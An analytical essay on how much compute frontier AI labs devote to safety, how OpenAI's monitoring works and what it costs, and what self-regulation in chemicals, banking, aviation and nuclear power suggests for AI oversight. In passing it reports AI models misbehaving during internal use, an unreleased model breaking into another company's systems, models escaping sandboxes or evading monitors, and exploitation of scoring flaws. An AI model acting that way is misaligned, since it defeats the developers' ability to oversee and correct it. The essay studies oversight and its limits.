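Anthropic published its figure in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The estimate covered 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In the same week, research carried out by AI used about 12%, compared with 6% for safety.

Safety work received an even smaller share of Anthropic's total computing power. Gan calculates from the company's accounts that serving paying customers made up at most 27–38% of its spending on computing. If serving customers took that full share and the rest went to research, safety received about 4% of the total.

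Epoch AI, a research group, used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing for research and development. If safety had received 6% of that $4.1 billion, it would have received about $250 million, compared with almost $1.4 billion at one-third. This comparison is rough because it applies a share from one week in 2026 to the 2025 budget. Epoch AI's breakdown has no category for safety.

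The 6% may understate Anthropic's safety effort, since it leaves out salaries, and an unusually large training run that week would have lowered safety's share. It may also be higher than usual, and nobody outside the company can compare it with other weeks. In a passage Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", so it could quickly raise or cut the safety share by moving chips between customers, research and safety.

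A shortage of cash does not explain the low share. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock market filing, notes that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. But the company says that demand for its computing power has usually exceeded supply. Safety teams therefore compete with paying customers and capability researchers for chips.

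Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not seem to have published comparable figures. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tries to get around this by estimating how the safety share of each company's published research changed over time. A language model judged from the titles of research papers and posts whether each was about safety.

This method takes little work to carry out or repeat, but it measures publications rather than spending. Google DeepMind has an index of papers, while the lists for OpenAI and Anthropic come from posts on their websites, so the author warns against comparing them directly. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep capability research secret, and publicising safety research can help their reputation. The safety share of their publications could therefore be much higher than the safety share of their work.

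### Is testing getting shorter?

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with months previously. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That is plausible for tests made up of thousands of written questions, but less plausible for tests in which experts look for dangers nobody has thought of.

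No similar account seems to have appeared for 2026, although some dates are public. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after first warning that the model might have reached its Critical threshold. During those weeks the company did a great deal of testing, but it also had to build the safeguards before it could test them.

Running the same tests for more days might not help much. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company had trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. When OpenAI let some staff use it, it behaved badly in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and improved its safeguards. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that staff had used the model for extended mathematical work, including a disproof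 of the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The persistence that made the model good at mathematics also gave it more chances to do things its users did not want.

An hour-long test cannot show what a model will do on the second day of a task. As models work alone for longer, developers need longer tests, which use more computing power, to maintain the same level of assurance. Monitored use by staff can fill some of the gap, but the company then takes the risk while it is still measuring it.

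### What does 20% for monitoring cost?

OpenAI's monitoring, which it expanded in August 2026, is the clearest recent example of a continuing safety cost. Small detectors check a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring would take extra compute equal to roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model, as opposed to updating its weights. Because monitoring is added to the useful work, it takes 20 units out of every 120, or one-sixth. Even a company that had to monitor everything would get about 83 units of useful work from every 100 units of compute. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstated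 the share when it described this as giving a fifth of a computing cluster to policing AI.

OpenAI required the monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and for all use of Astra with tools. It did not say what share of its computing this covered. If a fraction m of useful work needs monitoring at a cost of 20%, then 100 units of computing power yield:

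100 / (1 + 0.2 × m)

The table converts the loss into weeks of work per year.

| Share of useful work that needs monitoring | Useful work from 100 units | Work lost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83 | 8.7 weeks |
| 50% | 91 | 4.7 weeks |
| 20% | 96 | 2 weeks |
| 10% | 98 | 1 week |

If monitoring covers more than a fifth of the useful work, it uses more computing power every year than OpenAI would lose by leaving all its chips idle for two weeks. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning probably wasted less than idling every chip would have, because the company could use some of them for other work.

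The delay may have mattered more to OpenAI than the idle chips, because competitors could keep working. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays". eWeek reports that a spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the monitoring costs directly to customers, so it would have to take the money from profits or other work.

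This is a substantial safety cost, and OpenAI deserves credit for accepting it. But 20% is OpenAI's own rough estimate, and the company says the cost varies widely between types of work. The percentage could fall because better detectors made monitoring cheaper without making it worse, or because OpenAI was monitoring less, and outsiders could not tell which had happened.

### Which spending survives competition?

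Theory predicts that companies will underspend on safety when the benefits go mostly to strangers. The few known cases broadly fit that prediction. OpenAI's superalignment team worked on a problem that no customer had yet, and it lasted less than a year. OpenAI expanded its monitoring of unreleased models only after one of them had broken into another company's systems.

Companies are more likely to keep funding safety work that also improves the product. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was training its most capable models to be more honest about their actions and less likely to exploit flaws in how it scored them. Customers want both, so competition might increase this kind of spending.

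Work that makes a model more useful can also speed up the development of more dangerous ones. Gan tests a case in which each unit of safety computing also advances capability by the same amount as a fifth of a unit of capability research. Extra safety work still lowers the risk, but to reduce it as much as possible on the same timetable, a company must take more computing away from customers or capability research. The safety research most likely to survive competition may therefore be less protective than one would expect from its budget.

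Monitoring falls somewhere in between. It mainly protects outsiders from models that customers have never used, but it also protects the developer's own systems and can reveal faults in training. After a public break-in, it reassures customers and governments too. That reassurance will probably matter less if a few years pass without another accident, which is also when a finance department might start to question the spending.

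Anthropic's stock market filing gives some idea of the pressure on safety spending. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the industry, has analyzed the filing. In his reading, Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, presents using AI to build better AI as the core of its business plan, and warns that rivals will win if it fails at this. A company trying to sell shares has reason to sound commercially ambitious, so the filing may understate how much Anthropic's leaders would sacrifice.

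The company's ownership gives those leaders some protection from impatient investors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the co-founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and the law requires Anthropic to balance profit against its public purpose. Outside shareholders therefore could not simply vote in managers who would cut the safety budget. The founders could still cut it themselves if a competitor pulled ahead.

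### Why outsiders cannot check the figures

Computing power should be easier to verify than most kinds of safety spending, because chips are expensive and companies already track their use. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic called computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor measurements such as the 6% figure.

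Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a fuller system in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. A company would record every job its chips perform, including the chips, hours, model, user and purpose. It would adjust for the power of different chips, sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and publish the totals. They warn that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but think extra checks could limit the error to about 6%.

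An error that small would be acceptable for verifying a large slowdown, which is their purpose. In their invented example, capability research falls from 66% of computing power to 20%. But if the error is 6% of all computing power, an audit could miss Anthropic's entire reported safety share, or report a share that size where none existed. Auditors could use such a system to check a one-third commitment, but not to tell whether a company had quietly cut its safety work from 6% to 4%.

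They would also need to agree on what counts as safety work. A project that stops a model cheating on programming tests makes it both safer and more capable, and a company with a quota to meet would count it as safety work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose counting doubtful cases as capability work, because counting capability work as safety work would let companies evade a limit. They add that the rule would be easier to apply if it did not exempt narrow safety research. But then a company under a strict limit would have to choose between safety and capability work, and it might well cut safety.

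An evaluator with access to a company's internal data may still be unable to show the public the evidence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic let METR study how quickly the company was improving its models, using about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. METR published its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed material could have helped other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, and it applies equally to a detailed breakdown of research spending, because rivals could see from how a company uses its chips which approaches it expects to work.

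## What happened when other industries checked themselves?

Outsiders cannot yet check most of what AI companies report about their own safety. Chemical makers, banks and aircraft manufacturers also spent years judging themselves, and researchers or investigators later obtained records that showed how reliable those judgements had been. In each industry, companies tended to use their freedom to suit themselves, often without lying outright. Some self-policing has a much better reputation, such as nuclear operators' reviews of one another, so these three cases are not a fair sample.

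### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful firms suffered for the failures of careless ones. In 1989 the industry's American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The association had about 180 member firms in the late 1990s.

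The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing their waste, for example, but did not set an amount. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

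King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme worked. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the emissions expected from a plant of that size in the same part of the industry that year.

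By this measure, the members were dirtier than other firms. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. But after 1990, members' yearly rate of improvement rose by less than two percentage points, while non-members' rose by about 11.

King and Lenox also found that members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sector. That result is weaker, because it was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for permanent differences between firms. The stricter test relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it was unlikely to detect an effect in either direction. The safest conclusion is that members showed no sign of improving faster.

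One explanation is adverse selection, in which a scheme mostly attracts the least desirable members. If the public cannot tell good members from bad ones, all members get the same credit for belonging. A heavy polluter gains most from that credit because it has the most criticism to escape. Another explanation is moral hazard, in which a firm makes less effort after joining because membership protects it from criticism.

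The evidence for adverse selection is mixed. Dirtier firms were more likely to be members, as the theory predicts. But many of them had probably joined the trade association long before it created Responsible Care, and King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join or clean firms left afterwards. They also acknowledged that members might have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more carefully.

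### Did later studies agree?

Later researchers tried to separate the programme's effect on pollution from differences between the firms that joined and those that didn't. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) looked for factors that would make a firm more likely to join but would not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. For instance, political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade its owner to join, but it should not by itself change emissions from the owner's Louisiana plant.

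A study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 estimated that joining the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain. In an earlier version of the paper, most estimates showed no clear change and a few showed a rise of 7–9%.

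That earlier version also shows how easily a company or trade association could wrongly call the programme a success by looking only at averages. Members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year in the 1990s, compared with 2.6% for non-members, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers compared similar plants.

Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that it prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave an estimate less than a quarter as large, but still favourable. An explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its workers, whereas its neighbours breathe most of its pollution. Members may therefore have followed the codes more closely where they had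 more to lose, much as AI companies have more reason to fix faults that annoy their customers than faults that harm other people.

The programme also helped protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one firm's accident did less harm to other chemical firms after the programme began. This protection may have given members less reason to worry about one another's behaviour.

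### What outside certification changed

King and Lenox suggested that "informed outsiders" might need to check members and punish those that fell short. The association partly adopted this idea. In 2002 it announced mandatory certification by independent auditors, which took effect in 2005. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the two researchers' work played a direct role in the programme's reform.

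*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either.

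The auditors' job may explain this. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that they checked whether a company had a system for setting, pursuing and reviewing its goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions. By 2002, government rules also covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so certification may have had little left to add.

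Like the original codes, AI safety frameworks let each company set its own targets. An auditor who only confirmed that a developer followed its framework would therefore be doing much the same job as the auditors of 2005.

A mediocre chemical company could hide among Responsible Care's 180 members far more easily than a frontier AI developer can among a handful of famous rivals. But researchers could discover what Responsible Care had achieved only because the law required members and non-members to report the same chemicals to the same database. Researchers have no comparable data on AI developers' near misses, so a failing self-regulation programme in AI could look successful for much longer.

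### Banking: when a bank's own estimate sets its costs

Banks fund their loans partly with their owners' money, called capital, and partly with deposits and other borrowing. Capital absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Because governments tend to rescue large banks that get into trouble, banks often prefer to hold less capital than is good for everyone else. Regulators therefore set a minimum.

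Under the older rules, an ordinary unsecured company loan of €100 required €8 of capital, however safe the borrower was. Basel II, an international agreement that Germany put into effect in 2007, let a bank use its own models to calculate the requirement. The bank estimated each borrower's probability of default within a year, and a lower estimate meant less capital. If the bank estimated a 0.38% chance of default, it needed €5.19 of capital per €100 lent. If the true chance was 0.54%, it should have held €6.09.

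A supervisor had to approve each model the banks used. The bank also had to have used the model for at least three years and had to check it against actual defaults every year. This was therefore a form of enforced self-regulation.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied German banks. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, the 45 that adopted the new approach were large and made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved their models one group of loans at a time, over several years. During that period, a bank's own estimates affected the capital required for some of its loans but not others, and it reported default estimates for both.

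This allowed an unusually clean comparison, because two of these banks lending to the same company should have estimated about the same probability of default. But for the same borrower in the same year, banks reported a probability 22–29% lower when the estimate determined how much capital they needed.

The banks underestimated defaults on loans under their own models. They predicted an average default rate of 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of these loans defaulted each year from 2008 to 2012. For the other loans, they predicted 2.6% on average, and between 1.9% and 2.6% defaulted. The banks could evidently make cautious estimates when doing so didn't cost them money.

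Behn and colleagues also divided the loans under the banks' models into four equal groups, from the safest to the riskiest according to the banks.

| Reported chance of default | Actual defaults as a multiple of reported | Capital per €100, using the bank's estimate | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
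| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The errors were largest for the supposedly safest loans, where a small reduction in the estimate saved the most capital under the formula. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion in total, or 76% more capital for the unsecured part of these loans.

The people setting prices at the banks seem to have known about risks that the reports to supervisors left out. Where Behn and colleagues could work out the interest rates, they found that banks charged more on loans assessed with the banks' own models than on other loans, even when the borrower was the same. This is evidence against an innocent explanation they consider, that the most optimistic bank tends to win each borrower's business and so ends up with loans it sincerely misjudged.

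The large banks gained the most. Because they needed less capital, they increased their lending by about 9% relative to the smaller banks that had stayed with the old rules. The reform therefore enlarged the banks whose failure would do the most damage, while leaving them with less capital to absorb losses than the regulators had intended.

### Weak banks and busy supervisors

Banks that were already short of capital had the strongest temptation to underestimate risk. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, studied large US loans that several banks had made jointly. Each bank reported its own estimate of the same borrower's risk, and banks with less capital reported lower estimates. The gap in the estimated probability of default could reach one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted value, and so its required capital,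 by about a third.

Plosser and Santos also found that each bank's estimates were more optimistic when its own capital was weaker, so lasting differences in temperament between banks can't explain the pattern. The weaker banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates on the loans, so they seem to have contained less of what the banks knew.

Supervisors in Germany had plenty of access but still missed that banks were underestimating default risk. They had to check hundreds of models, and they examined them one at a time, with too few defaults in each to be sure that anything was wrong. They also did not see the loans' interest rates. The banks did not lower their estimates for existing loans as soon as the new rules applied, which would have been the most obvious manipulation. Most of the underestimation came from new loans, which had no earlier estimates to compare against.

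In *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (2025), Behn, Haselmann and Vig argue for simpler rules, such as a minimum ratio of capital to total assets that ignores the bank's own estimate of their risk. A simple rule requires too much capital for some safe loans, but a bank has much less room to manipulate it. They also find that banks have less discretion when their supervisors are more distant.

A frontier developer that tests its own model faces a similar temptation, because finding a danger means expensive safeguards or a delay. If AI companies behave like banks, the ones under the most financial or competitive pressure will judge their own models most generously. A regulator could reduce the problem with a rule that doesn't depend on those judgements, such as requiring certain safeguards for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

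A bank's risk estimates are easier to check than an AI company's because borrowers default often. If a bank predicts that 1% of 1,000 similar borrowers will default in a year and the true risk is 2%, about 20 will default instead of 10, giving a supervisor good reason to doubt the estimate. Suppose an AI company estimates a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe and the true risk is also 2%. The chance of getting through 30 years without a catastrophe is 74% if the company is right and 55% if the true risk is 2%. Thirty years without one would therefore be weak evidence that the company was right, and evidence from a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

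AI regulators could instead count smaller failures, such as models escaping their sandboxes or evading their monitors. These happen often enough that regulators could compare their rate with a company's predictions. But a low rate of small failures is only indirect evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe, which might have a different cause.

### Aviation: Boeing employees working for the regulator

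An airliner cannot carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it has long delegated some of the work to people in the industry. Since 2009, a unit of Boeing employees has approved designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays the unit's members, and originally it also selected and managed them. In the years before the 737 MAX crashes, the unit had roughly 1,500 members, while the FAA office overseeing it had a few dozen staff.

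The US Federal Aviation Administration has reasons to let Boeing employees do some of the work of certifying the company's aircraft. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than any official does, and commercial flying became very safe during decades of delegation. But the two fatal 737 MAX crashes showed how delegation could fail.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Faulty readings from that sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

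The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, described strong commercial pressure to avoid anything that would require expensive pilot training. Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training. In 2013, Boeing staff discussed presenting MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might mean more certification work and more training. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed.

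In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed pilots would react within four seconds. According to the committee, several of the authorised employees knew about the test but did not tell the FAA.

The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the authorised employees who responded, 39% felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. An authorised employee had to tell a manager when a part was not good enough, knowing that the same company would decide their next promotion.

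Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, which harshly criticises both Boeing and the FAA. But the Transportation Department's inspector general, an independent government watchdog, reached a similar conclusion about the authorised employees. Its report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8* (2021), found that Boeing's structure did not make them independent enough.

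The inspector general also found that the FAA did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing had originally described it as a minor feature that would rarely activate. It later made the software much more powerful, but the FAA engineers certifying it did not learn of the change. By then, the FAA had handed most of the detailed certification work to Boeing, including for MCAS.

The regulator was also susceptible to pressure, since officials can find it easier to agree with a company even when they don't work for it. The House committee found that senior FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's specialists, including in a dispute over how well the MAX protected its rudder cables from engine debris.

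### What the FAA changed, before and after the door plug

In November 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX and began doing so itself. A law passed in December 2020 required the FAA to approve the individual engineers who act on its behalf, banned companies from interfering with them, and limited the agency's power to delegate approval of critical design features it had not yet reviewed.

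Boeing also reorganised its unit to distance members from managers responsible for delivering planes. An expert panel that reported to the FAA in February 2024 thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference, but warned that Boeing could still retaliate against members through decisions about salaries and layoffs.

The previous month, a door plug, the panel that covers an unused exit, had blown off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Boeing workers had removed the panel to repair rivets and put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place. There was no record of the removal, so nobody inspected the work. The FAA had been signing each MAX's final certificate itself for four years, but the cabin wall hid the fact that the bolts were missing.

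The FAA grounded 171 similar planes, limited MAX production to 38 a month and sent more inspectors into the factories. Its head at the time, Michael Whitaker, admitted that the agency had relied too much on auditing paperwork and too little on inspecting the work. In October 2024 the inspector general published a report titled *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues Are Not Effective*.

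The authorised employees also still faced pressure. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly because a company employee had pressed a member of the unit to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, even though the member had found that the plane did not meet the standards. Later that month, the FAA allowed Boeing to resume issuing some of the final certificates, with Boeing and the agency alternating weeks.

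Governments have few people who understand frontier AI, so they may be tempted to deputise company staff in the same way. Boeing's experience suggests that those staff would need protection of their pay, promotion prospects and jobs, and a way to report directly to the regulator. Outside assessors working inside a developer are in a better position because another organisation employs them, but they could still hesitate to upset a company that can choose not to invite them back.

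The late change to MCAS is an even closer parallel. The FAA's engineers had assessed a weak version of the software, which Boeing then strengthened. AI developers constantly change their models by training them further and giving them new tools, so an assessor's conclusions can become outdated while the company is still using them to justify a release.

AI regulators would also lack some of the FAA's advantages. The FAA could refuse to certify a plane, and it had detailed safety standards built up over decades. No government has comparable standards for frontier models. After two crashes five months apart, investigators could recover the flight recorders and notice the same pattern in both, and regulators could ground the whole fleet while Boeing fixed the fault. A developer that lost control of a model might be unable to shut down the copies.

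## When has self-policing worked?

Self-policing has its best record in American nuclear power. On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the worst accident in the history of the country's commercial nuclear industry. Utilities realised that another accident at any company's plant could put them all out of business, so before the end of the year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every company. According to CISAC's *Self-Regulatory Lessons From the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, a summary of a talk by INPO's former head James Ellis, the utilities supplied its technical staff and gave it significant authority over their operations and training.

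Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes in depth what followed, and its title reflects why the utilities cooperated. Suppose 50 equally careful utilities each run one plant. When the next accident happens, any given utility has a 2% chance of having caused it and a 98% chance of suffering for someone else's mistake. Making its own plant perfect would remove only the 2%, so to protect itself from the rest, it has to make sure the others are careful too.

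### How the nuclear institute works

Every couple of years, a team from the institute spends about two weeks at each plant. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other utilities, who can recognize a badly run control room. They spend much of their time watching people work, and what they see is harder to fake than the paperwork the FAA relied on at Boeing.

The institute gives the plant a numerical grade and sends the utility a confidential report. Rees describes an annual meeting at which the institute's president showed the chief executives how each had scored. A bad grade never reached the newspapers, but it embarrassed an executive in front of the peers best able to judge it.

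If embarrassment fails to move a chief executive, the institute can go to the company's board. Industry slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describe this formal follow-up, along with changes of leadership and pressure that can lead to a shutdown. The grade also affects what a utility pays for insurance and how much cover it can get. According to the same slides, some members challenged the institute during its first five years, but senior executives reviewed it and decided to give it more authority.

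The institute's peer pressure still needed backing from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's president then sent Philadelphia Electric's board a scathing letter, and this pressure soon forced out the company's two top executives.

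### How much credit does the institute deserve?

American nuclear plants improved between 1980 and 2000. Their output rose from 56% to 88% of what they could have produced by running non-stop, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Automatic emergency shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from about seven a year to less than one. No American power reactor has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island.

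Nobody can say how much of this the institute caused. Every American utility with a nuclear plant joined, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, as they could for the chemical industry's Responsible Care. The regulator also changed. According to an article from the American Nuclear Society, the NRC had believed it should regulate plants and not people, but after Three Mile Island and a series of mishaps elsewhere it became involved in questions of management, and its relationship with the industry became highly adversarial. Plant staff also gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed, which raised the average.

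GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) that the institute had no legal authority over utilities and that the industry had never meant it to replace the regulator, the NRC. The NRC could read the institute's evaluations, but GAO found no evidence that it used them as a substitute for its own inspections. At most, the NRC occasionally didn't send a safety notice when the institute had already sent one. The improvement is therefore evidence for self-policing alongside a strong inspector, but only weak evidence about self-policing alone.

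The institute also had failures. In 1997 it told Commonwealth Edison that its nuclear programme, the largest in the country, "has never run well", as Nuclear Engineering International reported. Few industry bodies would be so blunt with a major member, but by then the institute had been evaluating American plants for well over a decade, and its grades and private warnings had not fixed the problem.

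Staff may speak more frankly to inspectors who will not publish their comments, but outsiders then cannot tell whether anyone acted on what they said. In 1993 the watchdog group Public Citizen compared some of the institute's secret reports with the regulator's public ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, the group found a range of problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor made public.

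Other industries have found the institute hard to copy. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. In an interview carried by Insurance Journal (*Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety*, 2010), the commission's co-chair, Bill Reilly, said he wanted one "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority". The oil companies created a safety centre but put it inside the American Petroleum Institute, their main lobbying group, even though the commission had warned that the group's lobbying compromised it as a judge of safety.

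### When companies report their own violations

Environmental regulators have tried another kind of self-policing, and there are better data on it. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's 1995 Audit Policy, a company that finds, reports and fixes its own violation can avoid the punitive part of the fine. It normally has 21 days to report the violation and 60 days to correct it. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule. It does not reduce fines for repeat violations, serious harm, or problems it would have discovered anyway.

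*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed their own violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile shifted inspections and other enforcement away from these companies, and the improvement suggests that this was reasonable.

An earlier, 2008 version of Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* is less encouraging. Self-policing facilities had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution on average, but the strong evidence came entirely from facilities that already had clean records. Those with worse records showed no sign of improving. Disclosure may also be more a result of good management than a cause of it, since a company that has decided to clean up for other reasons has less to fear from reporting its violations.

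Companies also choose which violations to disclose. Pfaff and Sanchirico, in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), compared violations disclosed under the policy with those the agency found itself, and concluded that the typical disclosure was relatively minor. An AI developer could likewise earn a reputation for candour by reporting many small failures while leaving out a large one.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when companies keep their commitments to police themselves. They followed American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through.

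The finding that surveillance helped is consistent with the finding that threats did not. A company that promises reform while facing a penalty may mainly want the penalty to go away. Regular inspection gives a willing company some assurance that its rivals are not cheating, and gives managers a reason to keep funding the compliance staff. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace ordinary enforcement.

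### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way to combine trust with punishment. They pictured a regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base, where most cases should end. If a company refuses to cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning, then a fine, then criminal prosecution, and finally suspension or revocation of the company's licence. When the company starts cooperating, the regulator moves back down.

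The argument for starting with persuasion is that companies have mixed motives. Starting with punishment antagonises managers who would have complied willingly and teaches them to hide things, but persuasion alone will fail with a company that cares only about profit. Severe penalties should rarely be necessary, but companies have to believe the regulator will use them, because that gives them a reason to cooperate when it tries persuasion first.

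Ayres and Braithwaite drew a similar pyramid for whole industries. A government first lets the industry regulate itself. If companies abuse that freedom, it moves to enforced self-regulation, and after that to detailed rules of its own with increasingly automatic punishment. Enforced self-regulation is the most relevant step for AI, and it works as follows:

1. The company writes safety rules suited to its own operations.
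2. The regulator approves the rules or sends them back, after outside groups have had a chance to comment.
3. The company's own compliance staff enforce the rules from day to day.
4. If managers overrule the compliance staff, the head of compliance has to tell the regulator.
5. The regulator audits the compliance unit and can punish a breach of the company's rules as a breach of the law.

Step 4 would make a large difference at OpenAI, where leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice and is not expressly required to tell even the board's safety committee when it does so. Under enforced self-regulation, a chief executive could still reject the advice, but a public official would soon ask why. California's "trust but verify" law, SB 53, omits step 2, so developers do not need state approval for their frameworks.

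### Regulating how a company manages itself

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains why a government might leave so much of the management of hazards to companies. A technology-based rule requires companies to use particular equipment or methods, such as a specific filter. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a maximum level of pollution, and lets companies choose how to achieve it. Management-based regulation requires companies to look for their own hazards, plan how to control them and show that they are doing so.

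Food safety is one case study. A seafood processor has to work out where contamination could enter, set a limit at each critical point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, monitor it, and record what staff did when a batch missed the limit. No official could write a good plan for every factory, and testing every fish would be impossible.

Management-based regulation suits industries where companies differ too much for one technical rule and where regulators cannot easily measure results. Frontier AI meets both conditions, because developers change their methods every few months and nobody can measure the yearly risk of a catastrophe. A law that requires a safety framework is management-based regulation, even if its drafters never used the term.

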